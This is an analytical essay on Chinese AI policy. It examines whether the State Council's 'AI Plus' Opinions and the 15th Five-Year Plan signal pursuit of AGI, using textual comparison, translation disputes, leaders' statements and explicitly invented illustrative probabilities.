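The Opinions contain only two numerical targets, both for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The other goals have dates but no quantities. The core industries of the "intelligent economy" should be growing rapidly by 2027, and that economy should be a major source of China's growth by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

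The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) uses the same term, 普及率, for 2027 and 2030, though CSET's translators write "penetration rate" for the first and "adoption rate" for the second. The document does not define the rate, so ministries and localities have to work out what to count. Some are already moving quickly. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) sets goals of more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027.

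The missing definition has led to some bold interpretations. The mistaken idea that China wants AI in 90% of its economy goes back at least to *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary published a week after the document's release. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean 70% of people in China. The 2030 target would then be very demanding, since only 79.7% of the population was using the internet in August 2025. But it looks easier to meet because the product list includes AI phones and computers, which many people may get just by replacing an old device.

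Neither percentage measures what an AI model can do, and officials could meet both with phones, cars and office assistants that fall far short of AGI. Agents run on general models, so better models would make agents easier to spread. But the Jamestown Foundation goes further than the text when it calls the targets "AGI-linked" and argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

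The goal for 2035, an "intelligent society", sounds grander. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (Backer, 2025) reprints a *Guangming Daily* essay by Shi Ying, a professor at Northwest A&F University, who compares the term to "Bronze Age" or "steam age". On this account, the term names a period's dominant technology and doesn't mean that society itself becomes intelligent. Shi also insists that AI is a tool and cannot become anything else. This is one scholar's view, but it shows that a Chinese reader can take the 2035 goal seriously without expecting AGI.

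### Eight supporting tasks

The State Council numbers the supporting tasks from 7 to 14, continuing the count from the six fields.

| Task | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Models | Basic theory, several technical paths, new model architectures, more efficient training |
| 8 | Data | High-quality datasets built for applications; copyright rules; payment for data suppliers |
| 9 | Compute | Breakthroughs in AI chips and very large clusters; a connected national network |
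| 10 | Conditions for applications | National pilot bases, shared industry platforms, tolerance for failed trials |
| 11 | Open source | Shared models and tools; university credit for contributions |
| 12 | Talent | AI education at every level; new ways of training leading researchers |
| 13 | Money and law | Patient capital, public procurement, AI legislation |
| 14 | Security | Protection against opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias |

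Tasks 8 and 10 are about putting AI to use, and tasks 11, 13 and 14 would help almost any AI policy. The evidence for wider ambitions comes mainly from tasks 7, 9 and 12.

In task 7, the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new underlying architectures, the basic designs of models. A government that only wanted to spread existing models would have less reason to fund new designs. The clause also suits people who want AGI but doubt that current methods will achieve it, a common position among Chinese policy advisers. But new architectures can also simply make models more efficient. At a panel in Davos in January 2026, Yutong Zhang, president of Moonshot, cited the company's Kimi Linear design, which changes how a model relates the parts of a text to one another and runs faster than the standard method. She said Moonshot had never been able to simply scale up its compute.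 In the next sentence of task 7, the State Council calls for more efficient training and inference (running a finished model), which would benefit a country short of chips whatever its position on AGI.

Task 9 fits less well with a policy purely about applications. It calls for faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, in which many thousands of chips work together on one job. Developers need such clusters mainly to train frontier models. A company that only serves users can generally spread the work over many smaller groups of chips. Still, the State Council gives no size, date or budget for the clusters, and most of the task is about distributing computing power by linking data centres, matching supply with demand, and making cloud computing cheap and easy to use.

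In task 12, the State Council encourages talented people to explore AI's "uncharted territories" (无人区). Xi used the same word in his 2018 appeal to scientists, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The repetition is weak evidence that the leadership still wanted original research, because Chinese officials habitually reuse the leader's phrases and this one appears in a sentence about giving young researchers more freedom, with no project attached.

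### How the wording divides between use and research

Word counts give a rough measure of the document's emphasis. In the Chinese text, 应用 ("application" or "use") appears about 35 times, 芯片 ("chip") once and 通用人工智能 ("general-purpose AI") never. 大模型 ("large model") also appears once, in reference to the scientific models. The State Council's most emphatic adverb, which CSET translates as "vigorously", appears five times, all in the passages on the six fields. It is used for AI-native products, manufacturing equipment, farm machinery, smart devices and skills training.

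These counts show where the drafters put their emphasis, and they fit the expectation reading. But they are a poor measure of commitment, because one sentence about chips could lead to more spending than a page about smart homes, and the Opinions contain no spending figures for either.

The official explanations published with the document also stress use. According to the financial news site cnyes, the NDRC pointed to three problems, none of them a shortage of frontier capability: people disagreed about what AI was for, suppliers and customers had trouble finding each other, and projects stalled at the "last mile" before practical use. Zhang and Huo (2025) opened their *People's Daily* commentary of 27 August with Xi's familiar pairing of self-reliance and "application orientation". Huo directs a centre at the NDRC.

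The longest of these explanations contains evidence for both sides. Zhou Min, a deputy director of the State Information Center, wrote it for the NDRC, and Backer reprints it with the Opinions. Zhou describes AI Plus as a leap from technological breakthroughs to "full-factor empowerment", which sounds as if the hard research were over. But Zhou also calls it a systematic plan for the high ground of AI technology, and describes a spiral in which innovation and applications each lead to more of the other. Similarly, the science section of the Opinions says demand for new uses is supposed to lead to scientific breakthroughs. Zhou does not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) either.

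The South China Morning Post opinion article *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth* says that the directive "stops short of" pursuing AGI, but that its emphasis on foundational capabilities reflects ambitions beyond immediate applications. This is a fair summary of the text, which leaves open whether those ambitions extend to AGI or only to better and cheaper models made in China.

### Gong Ke's remark at Davos

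Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told a Davos panel on 21 January 2026 that the document does not mention AGI or chips. The transcript is in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

Gong was right about AGI but wrong about chips. Task 9 opens with support for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips", and the Chinese verb, 攻坚, is a military metaphor for storming a fortified position. He was speaking in English on a live panel and may have been thinking of the headline goals, which do not include chips. His mistake matters to the argument because leaving chips out would suggest a government happy to spread whatever AI it could get, whereas the document presents chips as a problem to overcome.

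Gong also said the omission meant only that the government was putting more emphasis on diffusion, and he warned against concluding, as many people do, that it failed to understand the importance of AGI or chips. He was not speaking for the State Council, but his explanation is closer to the coexistence reading than to the expectation reading.

Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) attributes the remark to an investor on the panel in one place and to Gong in another. More seriously, its summary describes a "strategic pivot from pursuing artificial general intelligence" to practical adoption, although Gong had not said that Beijing once pursued AGI and then gave it up.

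The moderator then asked Zhang how she saw a policy that focuses on diffusion and does not mention AGI. Zhang talked about China's factories, its retail market and the public's openness to self-driving cars. Moonshot names AGI as its goal, but she did not bring it up during the session, which was about AI in the economy.

### How much the silence about AGI is worth

An omission is good evidence of a lack of interest only when an interested author would probably have mentioned the subject. The Opinions do not mention the armed forces, but nobody concludes from this that the Chinese military has no interest in AI. They also do not mention American export controls, even though these affect nearly everything in task 9.

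The energy plan that followed in September 2025 is an even closer parallel. CSET's *Implementation Opinions*, an English translation of that plan, notes in its summary that the plan covers the use of AI by energy companies but not the supply of electricity to the AI industry. Officials dealt with that supply separately. At Davos, Gong described a programme that uses wind and solar power in western China to run computing for companies in the east.

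A calculation shows how this affects the case for the expectation reading. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose the State Council had a 95% chance of leaving AGI out of the Opinions if the expectation reading is correct, and a 70% chance if the coexistence reading is correct. Someone who starts with even odds between the two, setting the constraint reading aside, would reason as follows:

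1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4.
2. Even odds of 1 to 1 become odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the expectation reading.
3. Odds of 1.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 58%.

Because the document leaves out AGI, this person's estimate rises from 50% to 58%. The result depends mostly on the second probability, the chance that a government pursuing both goals would still leave AGI out.

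| Chance of silence if coexistence is correct | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the expectation reading, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 51% |

Anyone who treats the silence as near proof is in effect choosing the first row and assuming that a government that wanted AGI would almost certainly have named it in a document about deployment. That is unlikely, because the NDRC's stated reasons show that the document was a response to slow and patchy adoption. Beijing could also raise the subject elsewhere, and both the national AI plan of 2017 and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refer to general-purpose AI. However, task 7 deals with the fundamental capabilities of models and would have been a natural place to mention AGI. That is a reason to put the chance of omission at 70% rather than 90%, but it is far too weak to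 justify 10%.

A mention of AGI would have given outsiders much stronger evidence than its omission does. On the same invented numbers, the State Council had a 5% chance of naming AGI under the expectation reading and a 30% chance under coexistence. A mention would therefore have favoured coexistence by 6 to 1 and raised its probability from 50% to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the document would have used clearer wording than 通用人工智能, which is ambiguous.

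The clauses in the document are also evidence. Suppose the request for very large clusters was 60% likely under the expectation reading and 85% likely under coexistence. The ratio is about 0.7, which cancels the effect of the silence and brings the probability back to 49%. Multiplying the two ratios is only a rough guide, because the same drafters chose what to include and omit, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent. The constraint reading can also explain both features. Leaders who wanted AGI but lacked the hardware could say nothing about a goal they could not yet reach, while asking for the chips and clusters they would need to reach it.

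## General-purpose AI in national plans from 2017 to 2026

The State Council left the term general-purpose AI (通用人工智能) out of the Opinions, but Chinese authorities had used it before and used it again seven months later. It has appeared in two national plans, a Politburo summary and a set of city policies.

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | English rendering | Position in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
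| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theories of general-purpose AI | Last topic named in the first of eight research areas |
| April 2023 | Politburo readout | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to developing general-purpose AI | First of three short instructions |
| Spring 2023 | Beijing city measures | 促进通用人工智能创新发展 | Promote innovation and development in general-purpose AI | Title |
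| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general-purpose AI | Second half of one sentence in chapter 12 |

The term "general-purpose AI" has moved from a list of research topics to China's main planning document. How much this shows about China's AGI strategy depends on what officials meant by the term each time and what actions they called for.

### A research topic in 2017

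The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The goal was for China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The plan mentions general-purpose AI once, in a box that lists basic research topics in eight areas. The term appears at the end of the first area, which covers big data.

Few readers noticed the phrase at the time. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, renders it as "common AI". There is some basis for this translation, since the State Council uses 通用 in the same box for computing methods that many systems can share, and elsewhere for general-purpose chips. Grammatically, the phrase could even mean general-purpose mathematical models for AI, which would have nothing to do with AGI.

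The State Council came closer to the idea of AGI in a passage that does not use the term. It called for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" (混合增强智能) whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. It also wanted machines with superhuman perception, and early investment in research that might change the paradigm of AI. But the hybrid systems were to combine people and machines, with "the human in the loop", so this was not quite AGI in the English sense either. Readers who search the plan only for 通用人工智能 will therefore find a minor research goal and not the most ambitious ones.

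The 2017 plan combined these ambitious goals with an instruction to officials to "stay application-oriented" (坚持应用导向). The phrase was nearly eight years old when it made headlines after the Politburo session of April 2025, and it is a poor guide to what leaders think AI can become.

### The Politburo takes up the term in 2023

In late April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general-purpose AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The instructions appeared in a readout, the official summary of a meeting. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide identifies this as the first Politburo readout to promote general-purpose AI.

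The readout did not define the term, so the explanations in the state press matter. *Economic Daily* defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. An explanatory article in *People's Daily*, published a couple of months after the meeting, contrasts general-purpose AI with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can do only particular tasks. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* and Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) both cite this article as evidence that the Politburo meant something more ordinary than AGI.

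But the passage that Chan reprints makes this contrast less clear. *People's Daily* also calls general-purpose AI "strong AI" (强人工智能), an old name for machines with human-like intelligence, and describes it as able to draw inferences "like a person". It says that such a system, given a new task, would draw on related experience and knowledge to solve it creatively. In February 2025 Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Lab, used the term in the same newspaper to describe a transition from weak to strong AI.

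The 2023 article therefore described something between the two English terms. It took human reasoning as the standard, so a program with many uses would not be enough, but the system did not have to match people at most intellectual work, as most American definitions of AGI require. The best models of 2026 already do much of what the article described. The article also said general-purpose AI was in its "early stages", according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, so its readers had no reason to expect a sudden breakthrough.

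Ministries and cities responded modestly to the instruction. The industry ministry made general-purpose AI one focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. That is about 1% of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building.

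### Beijing city's measures of 2023

Beijing's city government responded within weeks with two documents that had general-purpose AI in their titles. One was a set of measures to promote innovation (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施), and the other was a plan for partnerships with industry. The city is home to many of China's leading AI companies and institutes, so its policies matter more than those of most local governments.

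Heide's summary shows that the city was mainly trying to help developers of large models. The city called the need for compute "urgent" (紧迫) and planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, drawing on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei if that was not enough. It also set up a data partnership with nine initial members and considered opening more of the government's own data for training.

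Chan finds that the measures "hardly" differ from ordinary AI policy and that the city used AI and AGI almost interchangeably. Most of the provisions do resemble ordinary AI policy, since any developer of large models needs chips and data. Some of the research goals were more distinctive. The city wanted work on the basic theory of reasoning, on AI agents and on alternative ways to build general systems. It was also interested in aligning models with human intentions (人类意图对齐), which American AGI companies were also studying.

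In practice, general-purpose AI in 2023 meant large models and whatever might come after them. Heide saw a clear shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind, and the city's demand for compute supports this. But a government can adopt these companies' methods without expecting human-level AI, and the many cities that wanted something like ChatGPT in 2023 did not necessarily all expect it.

### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

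The 15th Five-Year Plan came out almost three years after the Politburo's readout. Its passage on general-purpose AI is in Part Four, on digital development. It comes in chapter 12, which EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, titles "Strengthened Efficient Supply of Computing Power, Algorithms, and Data". Section 2 of the chapter deals with models and algorithms in five sentences. In them the State Council asks for:

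1. faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies, better model architectures, and closer coordination between models, chips, cloud services and applications;
2. new ways of organising research on algorithms, and more efficient methods of training and running models;
3. innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and exploration of development paths for general-purpose AI;
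4. general-purpose large models and industry-specific models that develop in step, with high-value uses to bring models into service and improve them;
5. a system for evaluating what models can do.

The clause about general-purpose AI has twelve characters: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, regards it as the closest the Plan comes to mentioning AGI. In the same collection, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the Plan, up from six in its predecessor. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, counts 30. On either count, general-purpose AI makes up a very small share of the mentions.

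The drafters' inclusion of general-purpose AI is still significant. AI Safety in China observes that much of the Plan's language on AI repeats the Opinions almost word for word. The requests for basic theory, new architectures and more efficient training had all appeared in the Opinions seven months earlier, but general-purpose AI had not. Someone apparently decided to add it, which is better evidence of intent than a phrase carried over from an earlier text.

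### How much "explore" commits anyone to

The verb 探索 ("explore") is one of the least demanding in the Plan. The State Council uses it for trials, unsettled questions and ideas that may fail. Officials are to explore rules on who owns AI-generated content, building computing centres offshore, and spring and autumn school holidays. A province could satisfy an instruction to explore general-purpose AI by funding a small laboratory.

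The Plan has much stronger language for urgent technologies. In chapter 8, the State Council orders "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), a news report republished by MIT FutureTech, connects these measures to AI leadership. The State Council's list is open-ended and could cover AI, but does not name it. In the next section, the State Council puts AI first among the frontier sciences and calls for faster breakthroughs in its basic theory, but does not mention general-purpose AI.

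Analysts draw similar conclusions from the cautious verb. Kendra Schaefer suggests in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that Beijing may doubt that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. According to AI Safety in China, the wording implies neither a short timeline nor confidence in any one method. Costigan takes "pathways" to mean that the goal is at least a few years away.

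All three interpretations are plausible, and "explore" is consistent with each. Leaders might have chosen the word because they doubted AGI or because they lacked the chips for it. They might also have expected AGI soon but chosen a modest verb to avoid alarming other countries or encouraging local officials to waste money on it. The word is good evidence that the Plan does not order a race, but weaker evidence of what leaders privately expect.

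### Its place beside agents and embodied AI

The first half of the same sentence may show where officials expect progress towards general-purpose AI to come from. Qian believes it lists multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence as ways to reach general-purpose AI. On this view, Chinese scientists who think intelligence must learn from the physical world have got their theory into the national plan. Qian points to a 2025 speech on AGI in which Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University described swarms of agents that create collective intelligence (群体智能), the same Chinese term the Plan uses for swarm intelligence.

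However, 群体智能 was in official use long before Zhang's speech. In 2017 the State Council made it a separate research area and listed it among the fields where it wanted major breakthroughs by 2030. Its appearance in 2026 could simply continue existing policy. Agents and embodied AI are newer to the national plans, so they support Qian's argument better.

It is also unclear how the two halves of the sentence are related. Only a comma separates them, so the drafters may have meant general-purpose AI as one more research topic on the list. Embodied AI appears again in chapter 5, among the technologies that the State Council wants to become new sources of economic growth. The others include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G, but not general-purpose AI. Officials gave no sign there that they saw embodied AI mainly as a route to AGI.

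In the fourth sentence, the State Council says it wants high-value uses to bring models into service and drive their "iterative upgrading" (迭代升级), so it expects use to improve the models as well as the economy. This fits the coexistence reading. But the State Council is referring to general-purpose large models and industry models, which already exist, and it does not claim that improving them through use leads to general-purpose AI.

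### The commanding heights of application

Chapter 13 covers the use of AI, and its language is far more competitive. The State Council orders the full implementation of AI Plus and tells officials to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial application" (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). "Commanding heights" is a military metaphor for high ground that lets an army control the land around it. In 2017 the State Council had used the same metaphor for AI science and technology, whose commanding heights (人工智能科技制高点) it wanted China to occupy by 2030.

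In the Plan, Beijing keeps its older ambition to lead in science and adds a second one for industry, rather than settling for leadership in applications. In the introduction to Part Three, the State Council tells the country to seize the commanding heights of science and technology in general (抢占科技发展制高点).

The contrast within Part Four is more informative. The State Council wants to seize the lead in applying AI, but only to explore general-purpose AI. The introduction to Part Four mentions AI Plus but not general-purpose AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that Beijing is prioritising broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. It says Beijing treats AI as a "general-purpose technology". That is Ding's category for inventions such as electricity and is unrelated to the term 通用人工智能.

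Many observers had expected this emphasis. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a preview for the Berlin research institute MERICS, predicted that diffusion and self-reliance would dominate the Plan's approach to AI. It did not discuss general-purpose AI. AI Safety in China calls the clause the Plan's "most novel addition" on AI development, but still describes Beijing as concentrating on nearer-term applications.

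Premier Li Qiang did not use the term in his Government Work Report that month. He asked for faster adoption of AI agents, praised China's open models and, for the first time in such a report, called for better governance of AI. Costigan infers that general-purpose AI is important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. That description is reasonable, though the term's omission from such a short annual report adds little evidence.

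### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The dispute over the translation is partly about the word 通用 and partly about what officials have in mind. 通用 means "in common use" or "usable for many purposes", so 通用人工智能 can be read literally as "general-purpose AI". But 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese translation of AGI. Wu Yongming of Alibaba, for example, describes AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and Chinese institutes that openly pursue AGI have 通用人工智能 in their names.

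Costigan prefers the literal reading. She argues that the Chinese term describes the range of uses for a tool, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. Chan reads the official texts of 2017 and 2023 in the same way. He wrote in February 2026, before the Plan came out, so his article is not evidence about the Plan itself.

Trivium China and Qian translate the Plan's term as AGI. So does Paul Triolo in the DigiChina collection, although he was one of the four translators who translated it as "common AI" in 2017. AI Safety in China also uses "AGI", but cautions that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the same connotations.

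Qian accepts that 通用人工智能 meant general-purpose AI in 2017 but thinks the Plan rules out that reading for 2026. She argues that the State Council mentions 通用人工智能 in one sentence and general-purpose large models (通用大模型) in the next, and treats them as separate tracks. If 通用人工智能 meant only AI with many uses, today's large models would already qualify, and nobody would need to explore how to develop it.

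This is good evidence that the drafters meant something beyond existing models, but it doesn't show that they meant AGI as American companies define it. In the second of those sentences, 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", because the State Council contrasts it with "industry-specific" (行业专用). The same contrast was central to the 2023 *People's Daily* article. The drafters could have meant a system that handles unfamiliar tasks in any field, without supposing that it would replace most human work or design its own successor.

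The meaning of "general-purpose AI" has most likely changed. In 2017 the term probably meant widely usable AI. By 2023 the state press was comparing it to human reasoning, while officials used it mostly for large models. In 2026 it seems to mean a more capable kind of AI that does not yet exist. The drafters must have known by then that Chinese technology companies used the same term for AGI, and they chose it anyway. "General-purpose AI" is still the safer translation, because "AGI" suggests superhuman machines and a decisive race, ideas that appear in none of the four texts.

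The choice of translation affects how foreigners react. A post on the forum LessWrong announced the Plan with the title *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One reply objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was a better translation. Another answered that the 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and that Five-Year Plans set national priorities that usually affect officials' promotion. Both replies are right on the facts, but superiors have almost no way to measure how well an official has followed an instruction to explore, so it will probably affect few promotions.

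### Was 2026 the first time?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (6 March 2026) called the Plan "the first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. Schaefer's later note makes nearly the same claim, using the words "first explicit reference".

This claim is wrong about the wording, because the State Council used the same term, 通用人工智能, in its 2017 plan. That plan was both national and consequential. The State Council addressed it to every province and ministry, set goals up to 2030 and gave the science ministry an office to carry it out. If the term is translated as AGI in 2026, the 2017 plan also mentioned AGI, unless there is a reason to translate it differently there.

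Qian's view that the term's meaning changed could explain Trivium's claim, which would then be that the Plan is the first major national document to use the term to mean AGI. That may be true, but it depends on a disputed interpretation and is much less certain than "first explicit reference" suggests. AI Safety in China more carefully calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. The term also seems to be new to Five-Year Plans, which is notable.

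A national AI law could settle the question by defining the term, but none seemed close in March 2026. The justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation, and the NDRC also wanted progress, but the legislature's leadership committed only to more research, in almost the same words as the year before. AI Safety in China expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. No new national AI plan was due either, because the 2017 plan's goals run until 2030. A definition of the term or a budget for it in a later law or ministry plan would be more informative than another mention.

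### Higher standing, but no date

General-purpose AI has become more prominent in Chinese policy since 2017, when it was one research topic among dozens. The Politburo endorsed it in 2023, and in 2026 it entered a plan that guides every ministry and province. The wording of the instructions has not strengthened at the same pace. The Politburo's 2023 phrase, "attach importance to", is arguably firmer than the 2026 plan's "explore", so the 2023 wording may have been the strongest.

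None of the three national texts sets a numerical target or a deadline for general-purpose AI, although officials have set both for the AI industry for nearly a decade. The 2017 plan had goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including growing AI-related industries to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, was still projecting that figure for 2030.

The Plan's clause is slight evidence for the coexistence reading. Suppose that a government pursuing both deployment and AGI had a 30% chance of writing a firm AGI goal into its Five-Year Plan, a 50% chance of including a soft line like this one, and a 20% chance of leaving the subject out. Suppose that for a government that fits the expectation reading, the chances were 2%, 35% and 63%. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that a government with doubts can hedge by including a soft line,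 which commits it to little.

The soft line is then more likely under coexistence, by 50 to 35, which moves even odds between the two readings to about 59% for coexistence. Omitting the subject would have put that figure at 24%, and a firm goal would have put it at 94%. The line makes it hard to maintain that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but a government that expected most of its returns from applications could easily have written it.

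## What Chinese leaders and officials have said

A speech by a named leader should be a more direct guide to what Beijing expects from AI than a national plan, which many people draft, although speakers tailor what they say to each audience. The table lists the main statements since 2024 and shows whether each concerns the expected benefits of AI, rivalry between countries, risk, or the timing of AGI.

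| Date | Speaker | Occasion and audience | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yin Hejun, science minister | Essay in the internet regulator's magazine, for a domestic readership | Rivalry, risk |
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice-premier | World Economic Forum in Davos, for foreign leaders and executives | Payoff, rivalry, risk |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping | Politburo study session; everyone else read a summary | Payoff, rivalry, risk |
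| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference in Shanghai, for foreign guests and the Chinese public | Payoff, rivalry, risk |
| 16 October 2026 | State Council, with Premier Li Qiang in the chair | Executive meeting, for ministries and local governments | Payoff, risk |
| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | News conference, for the press and industry | Payoff, risk |

AGI timing does not appear in the last column because the published accounts contain nothing about it.

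### The payoff in growth and industry

Leaders describe the benefits of AI in much the same way at home and abroad. At Davos, Ding said China was developing AI to speed up economic transformation, modernise the country and improve people's lives, according to the government's Belt and Road Portal. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that AI should upgrade traditional industries and help new ones develop quickly. He also wanted it to change how scientists do research, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET.

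Ministers have been more specific. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, promised work on brain-computer interfaces, autonomous vehicles and robots (Ma, 2026, *China to intensify R&D in artificial intelligence*). Yin called AI Plus "a new engine for economic growth" at a news conference on 24 October 2025. But he also promised new model algorithms and high-end chips (Li, 2025, *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*).

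The clearest statement of priorities came on 16 October 2026, when the premier and his colleagues heard a progress report on AI Plus. In its Chinese summary, the State Council tells officials to 以落地应用牵引技术创新, or let practical applications pull technological innovation forward. Applications come first, which fits the expectation reading, but part of their purpose is to advance the technology, which fits the coexistence reading. The State Council based this instruction on familiar Chinese strengths such as industry and engineering. It did not name frontier research or chips among them, so the constraint reading fits as well.

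Less than four months earlier, the State Council had a different emphasis. At a meeting on 29 June, it called for faster breakthroughs in key technologies and more "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and only then for large-scale commercial use, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). Xinhua's October report, which has the same title, does not mention such clusters. The agendas may explain the difference, because the June briefing was about AI in general and the October one was about AI Plus. Quoting only the October meeting would make the leadership seem more focused on application than it is.

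Wang, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, repeated the October formula on 3 November. She said the NDRC would give priority to uses in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the news conference. Her colleague Ren Zhongbao promised more money for basic research, including research that scientists choose for themselves.

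In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said the main obstacles to AI in manufacturing were cost, strict demands for data and reliability, and the variety of production settings, rather than the limits of large models. If officials agree, they have a reason to think that a much better model would not by itself deliver the benefits they want, which would help explain why they concentrate on use. The remark supports the expectation reading more than a general promise of growth does, although Yang was not announcing policy.

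### Rivalry at home and abroad

What officials say about rivalry varies much more with the audience. Ding said at Davos that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", in Geopolitechs's translation. Cao (2025) reports that he was replying to Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. In the official account from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he compared disorderly competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect, and asked for the United Nations to take the central role.

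Ding's warning carries weight because he was one of China's top seven officials, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes. But he also had a diplomatic reason to give it. According to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), the speech's "unspoken message" is that China is not the United States. Two months before the speech, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Ding could make China look responsible by declining to join a race to AGI, whether or not China was preparing for one.

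That same day, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a signed essay on how AGI would change war. The essay is not state policy, but it shows that AGI was an acceptable subject in the official press while Ding was reassuring foreigners.

Statements for domestic audiences are also more competitive. In his essay, which the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI covered in *AI Safety in China #14*, Yin called AI the "largest variable" in how countries' relative strength is changing, and said that rivalry among the great powers now centres on it. The essay appears to mention general-purpose AI only a few times, mostly in connection with language models. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy, said in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic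 question for China.

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should "win superiority in the field of AI". Specialists disagree about what he meant. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Kristy Loke concludes that China thinks it can beat the United States through adoption, without racing to AGI. Paul Triolo thinks the leadership regards falling behind as an existential threat, and he sums up its mood as "game on for AI supremacy".

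Loke's interpretation doesn't fit well with the sentence, in which Xi said that winning superiority would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He then discussed high-end chips and basic software, and turned to adoption in the next part of the speech. He evidently wanted more than a lead in factory software, but a country can seek the best chips and algorithms without aiming for AGI.

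In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Kendra Schaefer similarly sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi praised, as China's bid to compete over global rules.

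Chinese leaders may be trying to reassure foreign audiences and mobilise domestic ones, so neither set of speeches necessarily shows what they believe. Officials who want budgets have reason to exaggerate foreign threats, and diplomats have reason to play down their country's ambitions. Xi could also want China to win and still fear a contest without rules.

### Warnings about risk

Chinese leaders have become more willing to talk about the dangers of AI. Ding compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April 2025 Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found no earlier case of the leadership calling AI risks unprecedented. They also noted that the summary of Xi's remarks devoted a whole paragraph to safety, though it described no particular accident or misuse.

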